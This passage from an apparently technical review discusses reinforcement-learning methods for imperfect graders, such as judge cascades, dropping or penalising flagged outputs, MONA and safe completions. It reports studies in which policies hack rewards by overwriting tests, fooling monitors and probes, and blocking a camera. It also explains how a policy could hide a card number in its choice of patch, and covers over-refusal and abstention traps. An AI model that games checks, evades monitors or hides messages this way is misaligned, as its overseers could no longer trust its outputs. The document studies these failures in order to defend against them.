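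Newer cascades save money but add little accuracy. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests a cascade in which JEV, a cheap judge that returns only probabilities, sends the pairs it is less confident about to GPT-6. The cascade sent GPT-6 31% of 1,610 pairs, and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone at 41% of the cost. On two new sets of tasks, where JEV did much worse than GPT-6, the cascade had to send 74% of pairs to match GPT-6's accuracy. JEV's confidence was a less reliable guide to whether it was right when the worse answer had the more elaborate style.

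A cascade keeps the first judge's confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, looked at JEV's most confident errors in nine sets of human-graded work. Three other AI judges repeated those errors 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. So even passing these cases to another judge would rarely have corrected them. With the best possible thresholds, cascades that began with JEV beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. The repeated errors are the shared errors described in the previous section, and using judges in sequence does no more to remove them than averaging their scores.

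Escalation can also work inside a training run. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a policy with a reward model that compared pairs of answers. When a pair was too unlike the reward model's training data, a stronger judge, DeepSeek-R1, decided instead. In control runs, about as many pairs went to DeepSeek-R1 at random. The table gives the trained policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests:

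| Share of pairs passed on | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| About 6.5% | 28.9% | 26.5% |
| About 9% | 28.9% | 27.7% |
| About 18% | 29.8% | 28.5% |

Selecting samples by uncertainty worked better each time, though the gains are small. But when the reward model cannot tell a set of outputs apart, a random sample from that set is as good as any it could pick.

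### Leaving the output out of the update

If no better judge is available, the trainer can drop the output. This is not the same as scoring it at zero. Suppose a policy gives eight answers to a prompt. The grader marks three as good, worth 1 point each, and two as bad, worth 0. It cannot judge the other three. The table shows each answer's advantage:

| Treatment of the unjudged answers | Good (3) | Bad (2) | Unjudged (3) |
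|---|---|---|---|
| Score them as zero | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Drop them | +0.4 | −0.6 | None |
| Drop them, but count them as zero in the average | +0.625 | −0.375 | None |

Scoring the unjudged answers as zero gives an average of 3/8, and training discourages them as strongly as the bad ones. Dropping them raises the average to 3/5, so training encourages the good answers less, discourages the bad ones more, and has no direct effect on the unjudged ones.

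Their probability can still change. Write g, b and u for the probabilities of good, bad and unjudged answers. Let s_g, s_b and s_u be the gradients of the logarithms of these probabilities, which describe how each responds to changes in the model's weights. If the trainer drops every unjudged answer, the update points in the direction s_g − s_b, and

rate of change of log u = gb/(g + b) · s_u · (s_g − s_b).

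Unjudged answers therefore become more common if the changes that favour good answers over bad ones also favour them. Suppose right answers tend to be longer than wrong ones, and the grader cannot judge the longest. Training then makes answers longer, and more of them become too long to judge, without being penalised. Even in an idealised policy with one adjustable number for each of the three groups (good, bad and unjudged), the probability of an unjudged answer, u, changes because the three probabilities must add up to one. It falls while good answers outnumber bad ones and rises while bad ones outnumber good ones.

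Dropping unjudged answers can also favour an approach because the grader often cannot judge its results. Suppose approach A gives a good answer 60% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time. Approach B gives a good answer 30% of the time, a bad one 10%, and one the grader cannot judge 60%. If good answers score 1 and bad ones score 0, A averages 0.6 and B averages 0.75 among judged answers. Training moves towards B, although A produces twice as many good answers. If unjudged answers also scored 0, B would average 0.3 and training would move towards A.

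### Evidence from truncated answers

Most of the experiments on dropping involve *truncated* answers, which are cut off at the training run's maximum length. The grader cannot determine whether such an answer would have been right if finished.

*DAPO* (2025), a report on an openly released training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a series of changes to GRPO. By default, truncated answers received a penalty. The scores are for a 32-billion-parameter model on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, and each change is applied on top of those listed above it.

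| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Drop truncated answers | 36 |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
| Add a graded penalty for length | 41 |

The graded penalty starts at 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words) and grows linearly until it reaches −1 at 20,480. Dropping truncated answers gained six points over the default penalty, probably because many of them contained sound reasoning. Adding the graded penalty later gained another three points. Because each change was added to the earlier ones, these results do not show whether dropping truncated answers or using a graded penalty works better alone.

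*VL Norm* (2025) tested dropping truncated answers and the graded penalty separately on number puzzles, and neither helped. Dropping led to the longest answers. The graded penalty led to the shortest, which left the policy too little room to explore. In *UloRL* (2025), dropping made outputs lengthen so quickly that the researchers went back to scoring truncated answers as wrong.

Whether it is better to drop truncated answers or penalise them may change during training. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) raised the maximum answer length in stages. Dropping truncated answers helped in the first stage, when the limit was about 8,000 tokens, but penalising them worked better in the last, when it was about 32,000. A likely reason is that the short limit cut off many answers that would have been right, while answers still unfinished after 32,000 tokens would more often have been wrong.

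*EasyPPO* (2026) gives the clearest case of drift. It studied proximal policy optimization, which trains a second network to predict the yardstick. When the researchers dropped truncated answers from the training of both networks, the remaining answers improved, but the share of truncated ones approached 100%. The yardstick had become the expected score of a *finished* answer, so failing to finish was not penalized. The most stable and highest-scoring option was to drop truncated answers from the policy's updates but keep them in the yardstick, as in the last row of the eight-answer table.

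A trainer can easily count truncated answers and start to penalise them if they become more common, but can't do the same for flawed patches that pass every check. The trainer could drop all passing patches, but the policy would then learn only from comparisons between fallbacks and visible failures. Passing patches could then become more or less common for reasons unrelated to their quality.

### Dropping or penalising suspected cheating

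A trainer faces a similar choice when a monitor flags an output as probably bad. *Steering RL Training*, a 2025 benchmark by Wong, Engels and Nanda, compared the options on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, could overwrite the function that tested its code. Without countermeasures, the trained policy exploited the loophole in 79% of its attempts. When a monitor flagged an output, the researchers either dropped it or subtracted a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution.

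Even with a monitor that never made a mistake, cheating rose slowly to 0.9% with dropping, while penalties kept it at about 0%. Some outputs solved the problem but also overwrote the test function. The monitor did not flag these because the code was correct, so rewarding them also reinforced overwriting tests. With less accurate monitors, penalties still prevented cheating better than dropping did, but they lowered the policy's programming performance more because they also applied to innocent code.

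The rewards in a larger follow-up study show why a missed cheat does more damage when the trainer drops flagged outputs. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, gave 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, with a penalty of 3. If the monitor is right 90% of the time, a cheat earns 0.8 points on average:

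0.5 + 10% · 3 = 0.8.

An honest attempt solves the problem about 35% of the time and earns an average reward of about 1.25, so training favours honesty. If the trainer drops flagged outputs instead, the one cheat in ten that the monitor misses earns the full 3.5, while the remaining honest attempts average about 1.55, so training favours cheating, though more slowly.

That calculation assumes random errors, but the real monitors' errors were systematic. Wong and colleagues ran each setup ten times. Most runs still ended in cheating when the penalties came from an AI judge or from a *probe* that reads the policy's internal activations. Artificial monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made random mistakes did as well as the real ones or better. The policy had learned to make the real monitors fail. For instance, it added an explanation after the code in 5% of its cheats without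 a monitor and in 29% with a judge.

A second judge would have missed many of the same cheats. In the first three runs with one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training. The accuracy of three other judges, which the policy had not trained against, fell by 30% to 34%. Escalating to a second judge is therefore less reliable against a policy in training than it appears on a fixed set of examples.

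Under penalties, the policy changed its internal representations so that the probe no longer recognised cheating. Dropping avoided this because the probe no longer contributed to the reward, but the policy still cheated in ways that the probe had misjudged from the start. With AI judges, dropping was no better than penalties. Larger penalties suppressed more cheating, but when Wong and colleagues doubled the penalty and scaled it to the probe's score, the policy answered almost everything wrong in 40% of runs.

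The advantage did not appear in every task. In a medical chat task, the policy could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's mistaken guess. Dropping flagged outputs, together with using a more sensitive probe and easier questions, cut this behaviour by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a policy trained without the loophole. In a task where the policy wrote short biographies and could earn more by inventing facts, dropping flagged outputs made the probe slightly less effective.

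Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no method can guarantee success from the grader's verdicts alone. Suppose the grader accepts two groups of outputs, one right and one wrong. If the right group were wrong and the wrong group right, the grader would still accept both, and every record of the training run would look the same. So an update that makes the wrong group rarer in the first case would make the right group rarer in the second. This applies to any rule for dropping samples, unless the rule uses outside information such as an audit.

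Audits should include some cases where the grader withheld its verdict. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) points out that if nobody checks these cases, there may never be enough evidence to lower the threshold. Checking a random share is enough to keep the guarantee valid. If auditors check one case in ten, the upper limit on certification time grows at most tenfold.

### Letting the policy decline

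A policy may have some idea of how likely its answer is to be right, and a trainer can reward it for declining when the odds are poor. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a scoring rule for tests of language models. The instructions state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average score for giving it is

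p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p > t. This is Chow's rule with d = 1 − t. A mistake costs 1 point at t = 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. The patch example, with its values of +1 and −9, therefore has a threshold of 90% if declining is worth nothing.

Other scales give the same threshold. One rule in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected score than declining only when the chance of being right is above 75%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that such a rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

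Ordinary training often provides no such incentive. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns −1, a policy learns nothing from a group of one refusal and one invented answer, because both get the same reward. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for an invented answer. In training, refusals became more common in groups where they were better than the alternatives, and less common in groups that contained a right answer. This reward corresponds to a threshold of 50%, so it encourages a policy to guess whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

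Three-way rewards can also make a policy refuse everything. Early in training on hard questions, many groups contain only wrong answers and refusals. If seven of eight attempts are wrong and one is a refusal, the refusal gets an advantage of about +2.6 no matter how far it scored above the wrong answers, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores. Making refusals only slightly better than mistakes therefore does not prevent the problem. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" in which the policy learns to refuse before it has found the right answers, after which all rewards are equal and learning stops.

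Another option is to reward a refusal only if it includes a useful clarification. *Abstain-R1* (2026) does this with a strict checker that must approve the clarification. Such a refusal can serve as a fallback output. The researchers first had to train the policy on examples, because otherwise it would rarely have written a clarification good enough to earn the reward.

All these methods teach caution on questions that the grader can mark. When the grader misses flaws, the scoring rule rewards something else. Suppose a coding agent is 99% sure that its patch will pass every check, but thinks there is a 50% chance of a flaw that the checks would miss. With a threshold of 90%, submitting the patch earns an average of

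0.99 · 1 − 0.01 · 9 = 0.90,

while declining earns 0. The patch's true value is at most 0.5 · 1 − 0.5 · 9 = −4 on average.

The agent would decline when the grader withholds a verdict only if it carried over a habit it learned elsewhere. Training on questions with known answers might teach it to decline when it doubts that its work is right, or only when it expects a bad mark. Both habits earn the same reward if the grader marks correctly, but declining only when it expects a bad mark earns more if the grader misses a flaw.

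## When should a whole class of outputs be penalised?

A grader that cannot tell good outputs from harmful ones may still recognise the kind of output that tends to hide harm. For example, it may be unable to detect which large patches are flawed, but it can count their lines. A trainer can then give every large patch a low reward, including sound ones, to push the policy towards smaller patches. The trainer can apply this *class penalty* without judging individual patches or relying on the policy to report its uncertainty. The drawback is losing the value of the good outputs that the penalty rules out.

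### Actions that the overseer cannot explain

One very broad class contains every action whose rationale the overseer cannot follow. Christiano argued that even a mundane gap in the overseer's understanding could hide an attack. In an online discussion of his posts on designing rewards, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, asked why the overseer could not simply give a low rating to any action it did not understand. This would limit the agent to the overseer's own level, but that level rises during training because Christiano's scheme gives the overseer copies of the current agent as assistants. Dai also suggested that the agent could submit an explanation with each action as a hint for the overseer.

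Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that people may depend on such regularities to act intelligently. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. Under Dai's rule, an agent could never recommend a drug that nobody could yet explain. A stronger overseer would help less than it seems, because by the time it understood why action X works, the agent would have found a more complicated action Y that the overseer could not yet explain.

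Dai answered that the overseer need not know the reason. It could see from the record that X has worked, and approve. Christiano agreed that this kind of reasoning is too important to leave out, but thought it brings back the danger. Suppose an agent has to protect a computer network, and the overseer judges its success by how few attacks a detector reports. An action that stops attacks can then have the same record as one that makes the detector miss them.

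Dai pointed out that a person defending the network alone could make this mistake too. Christiano had argued earlier that people who make sophisticated decisions usually understand why they work, unless they got lucky or ran a very powerful search, and such a search would be dangerous for the same reason. The difference is probably one of degree, since a person tries a handful of ideas while training tries an enormous number and keeps those that score best. Training is therefore much more likely to end up with an action that scores well because of a fault in the detector, just as a learner with 1,000 barely tested actions tends to pick one that did well by luck.

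Christiano also doubted that the class has a clear boundary. Any real action has many consequences that people don't understand, so a rule against actions with unknown consequences would forbid everything. A rule against actions without a convincing rationale is easier to apply, but it covers a different set of actions. A reviewer may understand every line of a patch, agree that it fixes the reported defect, and overlook a flaw it introduces in another component. The rule would allow this patch and forbid a sound one that works for obscure reasons.

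Another commenter similarly objected to Dai's request for explanations, arguing that a system looking for harmful plans could choose one with an ordinary explanation. Dai expected further training to weaken the harmful aim, since the agent would get less approval if it pursued that aim. But Dai also thought that an agent optimising hard for approval would eventually find faults in the overseer's judgement.

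In a podcast interview, Christiano illustrated the dilemma with an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it works, or they can reject it. Rejecting all such proposals would mean "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do". Christiano added that competitive pressure is in some sense the only reason there is a problem, because without it developers could take things slowly.

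How much is lost by banning unexplained actions depends on how reliable the record of their results is. If the results dependably show whether an action worked, as they do for aspirin and would for most accelerators, the overseer can tell good actions from bad ones afterwards and doesn't need the ban. If the results show nothing, as with a detector that the agent can mislead, nobody knows that the action works, and the ban gives up only a possible benefit. The dispute therefore matters most for actions whose record is usually right but might not be. For these, Christiano's objection shows that the ban gives up a lot, but it provides no further reason to trust the record.

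### Terrain that the designer never considered

A trainer can define the penalised class by unfamiliar situations instead of unexplained actions. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine a designer who writes a reward function for a mobile robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer tests it on maps with only these kinds of terrain, but the robot later encounters lava. The reward function has no sensible value for lava, so a robot that follows the function literally may drive into it.

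The proposed solution treats the reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. A designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behaviour *on the training maps*. Let w be the true weights of the terrain features, v the weights the designer wrote, and φ(v) the average amount of each feature the robot encounters on the training maps when it follows v. Then

P(v | w) = exp(β · w·φ(v)) / Z(w), with Z(w) = Σ exp(β · w·φ(v′)),

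where the sum runs over every reward function v′ that the designer could have written, and β is higher for a more skilled designer. Bayes' rule turns this into a belief about the true weights:

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ(v)) / Z(w).

The training maps contain no lava, so the lava entry of φ(v′) is zero for every v′. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). If the robot's initial beliefs about the different weights were independent, its belief about the lava weight doesn't change, so it stays uncertain about lava even as it becomes more certain about dirt and grass.

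To plan a route, the robot draws a sample of possible weights from this belief and picks the route whose lowest score across the sample is highest. Suppose a shortcut across unknown terrain saves 4 points, and the sampled values for crossing it are −5, 0 and +5. The shortcut gains 4 points on average but loses 1 in the worst case, so the robot goes around. If the lowest value were −3, the shortcut would still gain 1 point in the worst case, so the robot would take it.

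The worst case needs a reference point, as in Zhu and colleagues' work on comparisons. Shifting a feature's zero point never changes which route has the best average, but it can change which has the best worst case. If staying at the start counts as zero under every set of weights, a very uncertain robot tends to stay there. If the average behaviour on the training maps counts as zero, the robot falls back on routes like those it took in training. The second choice worked best in a preliminary test, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps.

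Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava. In the easier versions, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. In the harder ones, it had only 50 raw sensor readings per cell, and the designer had forgotten that lava might exist. The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one. It also did better when two sensors whose readings had always matched in training began to differ, because it headed for a target that both sensors indicated. All methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, since the classifier had no label for lava and could mistake lava for the target.

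The same derivation applies to anything missing from the training maps, however valuable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold". A later project, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), subtracted the variance of the reward from its average instead of using the worst case. While its robot was still unsure of the true reward, it took very safe routes that earned much less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected asking the designer about unfamiliar terrain to be the key improvement, since each answer would remove something from the avoided class.

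Terrain is a favourable case for this approach because the dangerous cells look new. The approach would miss a flawed patch that looks ordinary, as would detectors of unfamiliar outputs. The approach also assumes that the true reward is close to some weighted sum of the available features.

### Plans whose benefits nobody foresaw

In long tasks, an early action can earn nothing by itself but set up a large reward later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls an undesired strategy *multi-step reward hacking* if it needs at least two steps to get a high reward and no single step would be enough. The paper's method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, reinforces an action only for benefits that an overseer could foresee.

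Ordinary training scores the action at step i by all the rewards that follow, r_i + r_(i+1) + … + r_T, possibly with less weight on later ones. MONA scores it by

r_i + A_i,

where A_i is the overseer's judgement of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what happens next. An agent can therefore still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

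An action affects later rewards by changing the situations that follow. Ordinary training adds those rewards to the action's score, so it reinforces actions that set up a later exploit. MONA leaves the later rewards out, so such a set-up gains nothing unless the overseer approves of it at the time. This works without identifying the plan as bad, so it also affects good set-ups whose purpose the overseer cannot see. Both kinds of plan tend to lose out to plans whose benefits the overseer did foresee.

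Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on three tasks, using the same rewards for both.

| Task | Result of ordinary training | Result of MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a programming problem, then write code that passes them | Very easy tests, and code that often fails better ones | Lower measured reward, but better code |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Decisions that depend on nationality | Decisions that do not |
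| Push one box into a hole in view of a camera | Blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes | Pushes in one box |

In the programming task, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests, and another copy of the model scored them for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code then earned a reward for passing those tests. With ordinary training, the reward rose, but the code did poorly on separate, high-quality tests. The model could already solve such problems, so the researchers first prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for learning. This makes the task less natural, although the difference between the two methods appeared across ten runs of each.

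The researchers deliberately biased the loan data so that the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the average monitor penalty was below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the model's score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its score.

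Penalising only visible faults can favour hidden ones, but the penalty probably was not the main cause here. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed its sign, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and the results hardly changed. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The camera task is a small grid world in which the episode ends when the camera detects a box entering the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives results for a version with a neural network, using the original researchers' released data. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases, and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never exploited the camera and did the task as intended in 99.9% of cases.

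### What MONA gives up

MONA's measured reward was lower in the two language-model tasks, but the reward it lost would have come from easy tests and forbidden information. True performance was better in the programming task. These tasks do not measure the loss that worried Christiano, because none offers a valuable strategy that the overseer could not foresee. Farquhar and colleagues expect such losses elsewhere. Their example is "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would have been very unlikely to approve it in advance, so MONA would have had little chance of producing it.

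How much MONA loses depends on the overseer's foresight. It would lose nothing if the overseer could estimate perfectly how well the best possible agent would do from each new situation. An overseer with less foresight can still train an agent that is better than an expert. If the overseer knows how well an expert would do after each possible action, the MONA agent picks the action with the highest value, assuming the expert takes over afterwards. The expert's own action is one of the options, so the agent's choice is at least as good. A standard result in reinforcement learning shows that an agent that makes every choice this way does at least as well as the expert overall.

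In the camera task, adding errors to the overseer's foresight made agents that looked only one step ahead less reliable at completing it. Counting rewards from a few more steps during training restored performance, but counting still more brought back the exploit. Even with large errors, some intermediate number of steps gave good results without the exploit. Finding that number required knowing which behaviour was an exploit, and a trainer would not know this if the flaw were hidden.

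Heath tried to replace the perfect overseer with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour and the probability that it belonged to the exploit, and the approval was the first probability minus the second. The best calibrated version produced no exploits, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. These agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, versus about a million for the original agents, and most results come from a single run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. So the experiment leaves open whether a realistic overseer can keep MONA's safety without losing too much task performance.

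Letting an overseer judge outputs by their results can bring back the harm it was meant to prevent. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model complete the task after each summary and used the copy's score as the approval. The use of nationality returned, because summaries that helped the copy make biased decisions now earned approval. A prediction market could fail in the same way if traders noticed that a summary revealed nationality and correctly predicted a high score without telling the overseer why. This supports Christiano's reply to Dai that an overseer who relies on what has worked before reintroduces the original danger.

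MONA also doesn't prevent flaws within a single step. If a flawed patch passes every check, the agent is rewarded as soon as it submits the patch, and the overseer approves of it as much as they would a sound one. Farquhar and colleagues advise using steps no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately. If an agent submitted each small change separately, a reviewer might judge most of them correctly but could still miss a flaw that no single change reveals.

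Farquhar and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of that time, and recommended more monitoring first. They developed MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate.

### Work that a weaker checker can follow

A class penalty costs less if the policy can learn to do the same work in an acceptable form. A sound solution that a checker cannot follow may have an equally good version that it can. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models to produce such versions. The training repeatedly updates three kinds of model:

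- a small *verifier* learns to predict whether a solution is correct;
- a *helpful prover* learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts;
- a *sneaky prover* learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

The sneaky prover gives the verifier wrong answers that are hard to detect, so the verifier gradually becomes harder to fool. The helpful prover gets no reward for a correct solution that the verifier rejects, so the training in effect penalises the whole class of correct but unconvincing solutions.

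During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People checking solutions under time pressure also became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions, but less accurate on the sneaky prover's. Wen and colleagues had found that training on approval alone could make programs harder to read and wrong answers more convincing, so it matters whether training produces a model more like the helpful prover or the sneaky one.

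Knowledge of the right answers separates the two. The trainer needs it to reward the helpful prover only for correct solutions and to teach the verifier which solutions are wrong. If the trainer counted every patch that passes the tests as correct, that would include patches with undetected flaws, and the helpful prover would learn to present those clearly too. Some of that clarity might still help, because a reviewer is more likely to spot a flaw in readable code. Kirchner and colleagues' result for people checking the helpful prover's work suggests this, but the experiment does not test whether it holds for flaws that the training labels missed.

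### Requests that may come from the wrong person

Chatbot developers have applied class penalties for years by training models to refuse dangerous requests. The model often cannot know why someone is asking. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how earlier ChatGPT models learned a *refusal boundary*. The model either complied fully or refused outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend.

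OpenAI's announcement *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user might be preparing for a Fourth of July show, doing a school project or building explosives. Because the request is worded the same way in each case, refusing it denies help to all of these users, while complying fully also helps the one building explosives.

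An invented example shows what this can cost. Suppose one in 1,000 people who send such a request intends harm. A full answer is worth 1 point to each of the others and does H points of harm when it reaches the one who intends harm. A refusal is worth 0. The average value of answering is then

0.999 − 0.001 · H,

so refusing is better only if H is above 999. At any lower level of harm, the model turns away 999 people for less benefit than they lose. A developer that tests its model only on harmful requests would not notice, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on such a test.

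Yuan and colleagues argue that all-or-nothing refusal works especially badly for *dual-use* subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be safe but a sufficiently detailed or practical one may help someone do harm. Their alternative, *safe completion*, judges the safety of the model's answer instead of the user's apparent intent, so the model can give as much help as is safe. OpenAI, which introduced the method in GPT-5, reports that it improved both safety and helpfulness compared with training on refusals, particularly for dual-use requests.

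Suppose, in the invented example, that a general answer is worth 0.7 to a legitimate user and causes only 5% of the harm of a full answer. Its average value is

0.999 · 0.7 − 0.001 · 0.05 · H, or about 0.70 − 0.00005 · H.

The best response now depends on the harm as follows:

| Harm of a full answer, H | Best response without a general answer | Best response with one |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 315 | Full answer | Full answer |
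| About 315 to 999 | Full answer | General answer |
| About 999 to 14,000 | Refusal | General answer |
| Above about 14,000 | Refusal | Refusal |

With the general answer available, avoiding detailed answers is worthwhile at about a third of the harm that would otherwise justify it, and outright refusal is unnecessary until the harm is 14 times as great. A good fallback can therefore justify a stricter rule about details and still leave users better off.

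Safe completion also lets graders judge an answer by how much practical detail it contains, which they can see, instead of guessing the user's intent from the request. Graders can still disagree about how much detail is too much, and they can miss harm that they lack the expertise to recognise. If they cannot tell a harmless detail from a harmful one, they again have to decide whether to penalise both.

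### When a class penalty is worth its cost

Class penalties work best on small classes that contain a large share of the flaws. In the patch example, penalising every passing patch when 2% are flawed loses half a point per task. But suppose an audit of 1,000 passing patches finds 20 flawed ones, 12 of them among the 60 patches that change login code. Replacing only those 60 with the fallback gives up 0.7 points on each of the 48 sound patches and avoids a loss of 9.3 on each of the 12 flawed ones, for a net gain of about 78 points. By contrast, a rule against everything the overseer cannot explain covers an enormous number of good outputs and may still miss flaws that come with a clear rationale.

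The policy must also have a better alternative to the penalised outputs. A class penalty on large patches helps if smaller patches can fix most of the same defects and the policy already writes some that training can reinforce. If a defect needs a large change, the penalty may leave it unfixed, so a trainer might do better to exempt such defects and spend the available review time on them.

High stakes strengthen the case, especially when nobody knows how common flaws are. Let g be the value of a sound output, −h that of a flawed one and f that of the fallback, as before. Suppose the trainer knows only that the share of flaws in the class lies somewhere between a and b, and that the break-even share lies between these two values. Compared with the better choice in hindsight, the most that a class penalty can lose per output is

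(g − f) − a(g + h),

which happens if flaws are as rare as possible. The most that accepting the class can lose is

b(g + h) − (g − f),

which happens if they are as common as possible. The penalty therefore has the smaller worst-case loss when

(a + b)/2 > (g − f)/(g + h).

Penalising the class is better only if the midpoint of the range is above the break-even share. With the usual values for patches, break-even is 7%, so accepting the class is better if the range is 1% to 10%, and penalising it is better if the range is 1% to 15%. If a flawed patch were worth −999 instead of −9, break-even would be 0.07%, and penalising would be better even with a range of zero to 1%. A trainer can lose far more by being too lenient than by being too strict, which loses at most 0.7 points per patch.

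Farquhar and colleagues give similar advice about when to accept MONA's restrictions before systems become much more capable. They would consider it for a safety property so important to the developer that even a low rate of disguised failures is intolerable, and only if the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all.

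## Does it help to prefer outputs with few acceptable alternatives?

A policy can hide something in its output only if it has a choice about what to produce. If it is asked to add two numbers, only one answer earns the reward, but if it is asked for a patch of several hundred lines, an enormous number of versions may pass every check, and it can choose among them for reasons the grader cannot detect. A trainer could therefore favour tasks and outputs with few acceptable alternatives.

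### Counting free choices

Suppose N outputs earn the same reward and a policy hides a message in its choice among them. Each output can stand for only one message, so the choice can carry at most log₂ N bits. Eight acceptable outputs allow three bits. A 20-digit card number takes about 67 bits, so a policy could hide one in a single output only if at least 10²⁰ versions were acceptable. A long patch easily has that many, since it needs only 67 places where either of two variable names would do.

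The limit applies to each output separately. A policy with one free yes-or-no choice per patch could spread the same number over 67 patches.

A flaw takes much less freedom than a message. If two patches pass every check and one of them is flawed, one bit of choice is enough to pick the flawed one. Still, a policy that wants to submit a flawed patch has a harder time when there are few candidates. Suppose each passing patch has a 2% chance of being flawed, independently of the others, and the policy submits a flawed one whenever it can:

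| Passing patches to choose from | Most bits carried | Chance of a flawed patch | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 6% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 18% | −0.83 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 87% | −7.67 |

With four or more candidates, the fallback's 0.3 is better. A policy that isn't seeking out flawed patches would still submit one 2% of the time in every row. Having few alternatives therefore protects against a hidden aim but not against honest mistakes.

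### Narrow tasks and repetitive policies

"Low entropy" can describe a task or a policy. A policy's entropy measures how spread out its outputs are. If a task has few acceptable outputs, any successful policy will have low entropy. But a policy can also have low entropy on a task with many acceptable outputs, if it always picks the same one. If that output is flawed, the policy does harm every time, even though its entropy is zero.

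A policy that always gives the same output can still be hiding a message. It may have chosen its patch from 10²⁰ versions because that one encodes a particular card number, and anyone who can decode the patch learns the whole number. The message can hold up to log₂ N bits, where N is the number of outputs the policy could have chosen, and seeing the policy repeat one output doesn't reveal N.

Some training methods reward repetition directly. In majority voting, which needs no answer key, a policy answers a question several times and earns 1 point for each answer that matches the most common one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such training drives the policy towards always giving the answer that was most likely at the start. If a policy starts out giving one wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 35% of the time, training drives it towards always giving the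 wrong one.

In practice, the policy can end up with worse habits than it started with. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution and how fast a wheel would turn, the model worked out both correct results in its reasoning but gave 0 as the final answer to each. Every attempt answered 0, so every attempt earned full reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), accuracy on separate tests collapsed at about the time the self-agreement reward suddenly rose.

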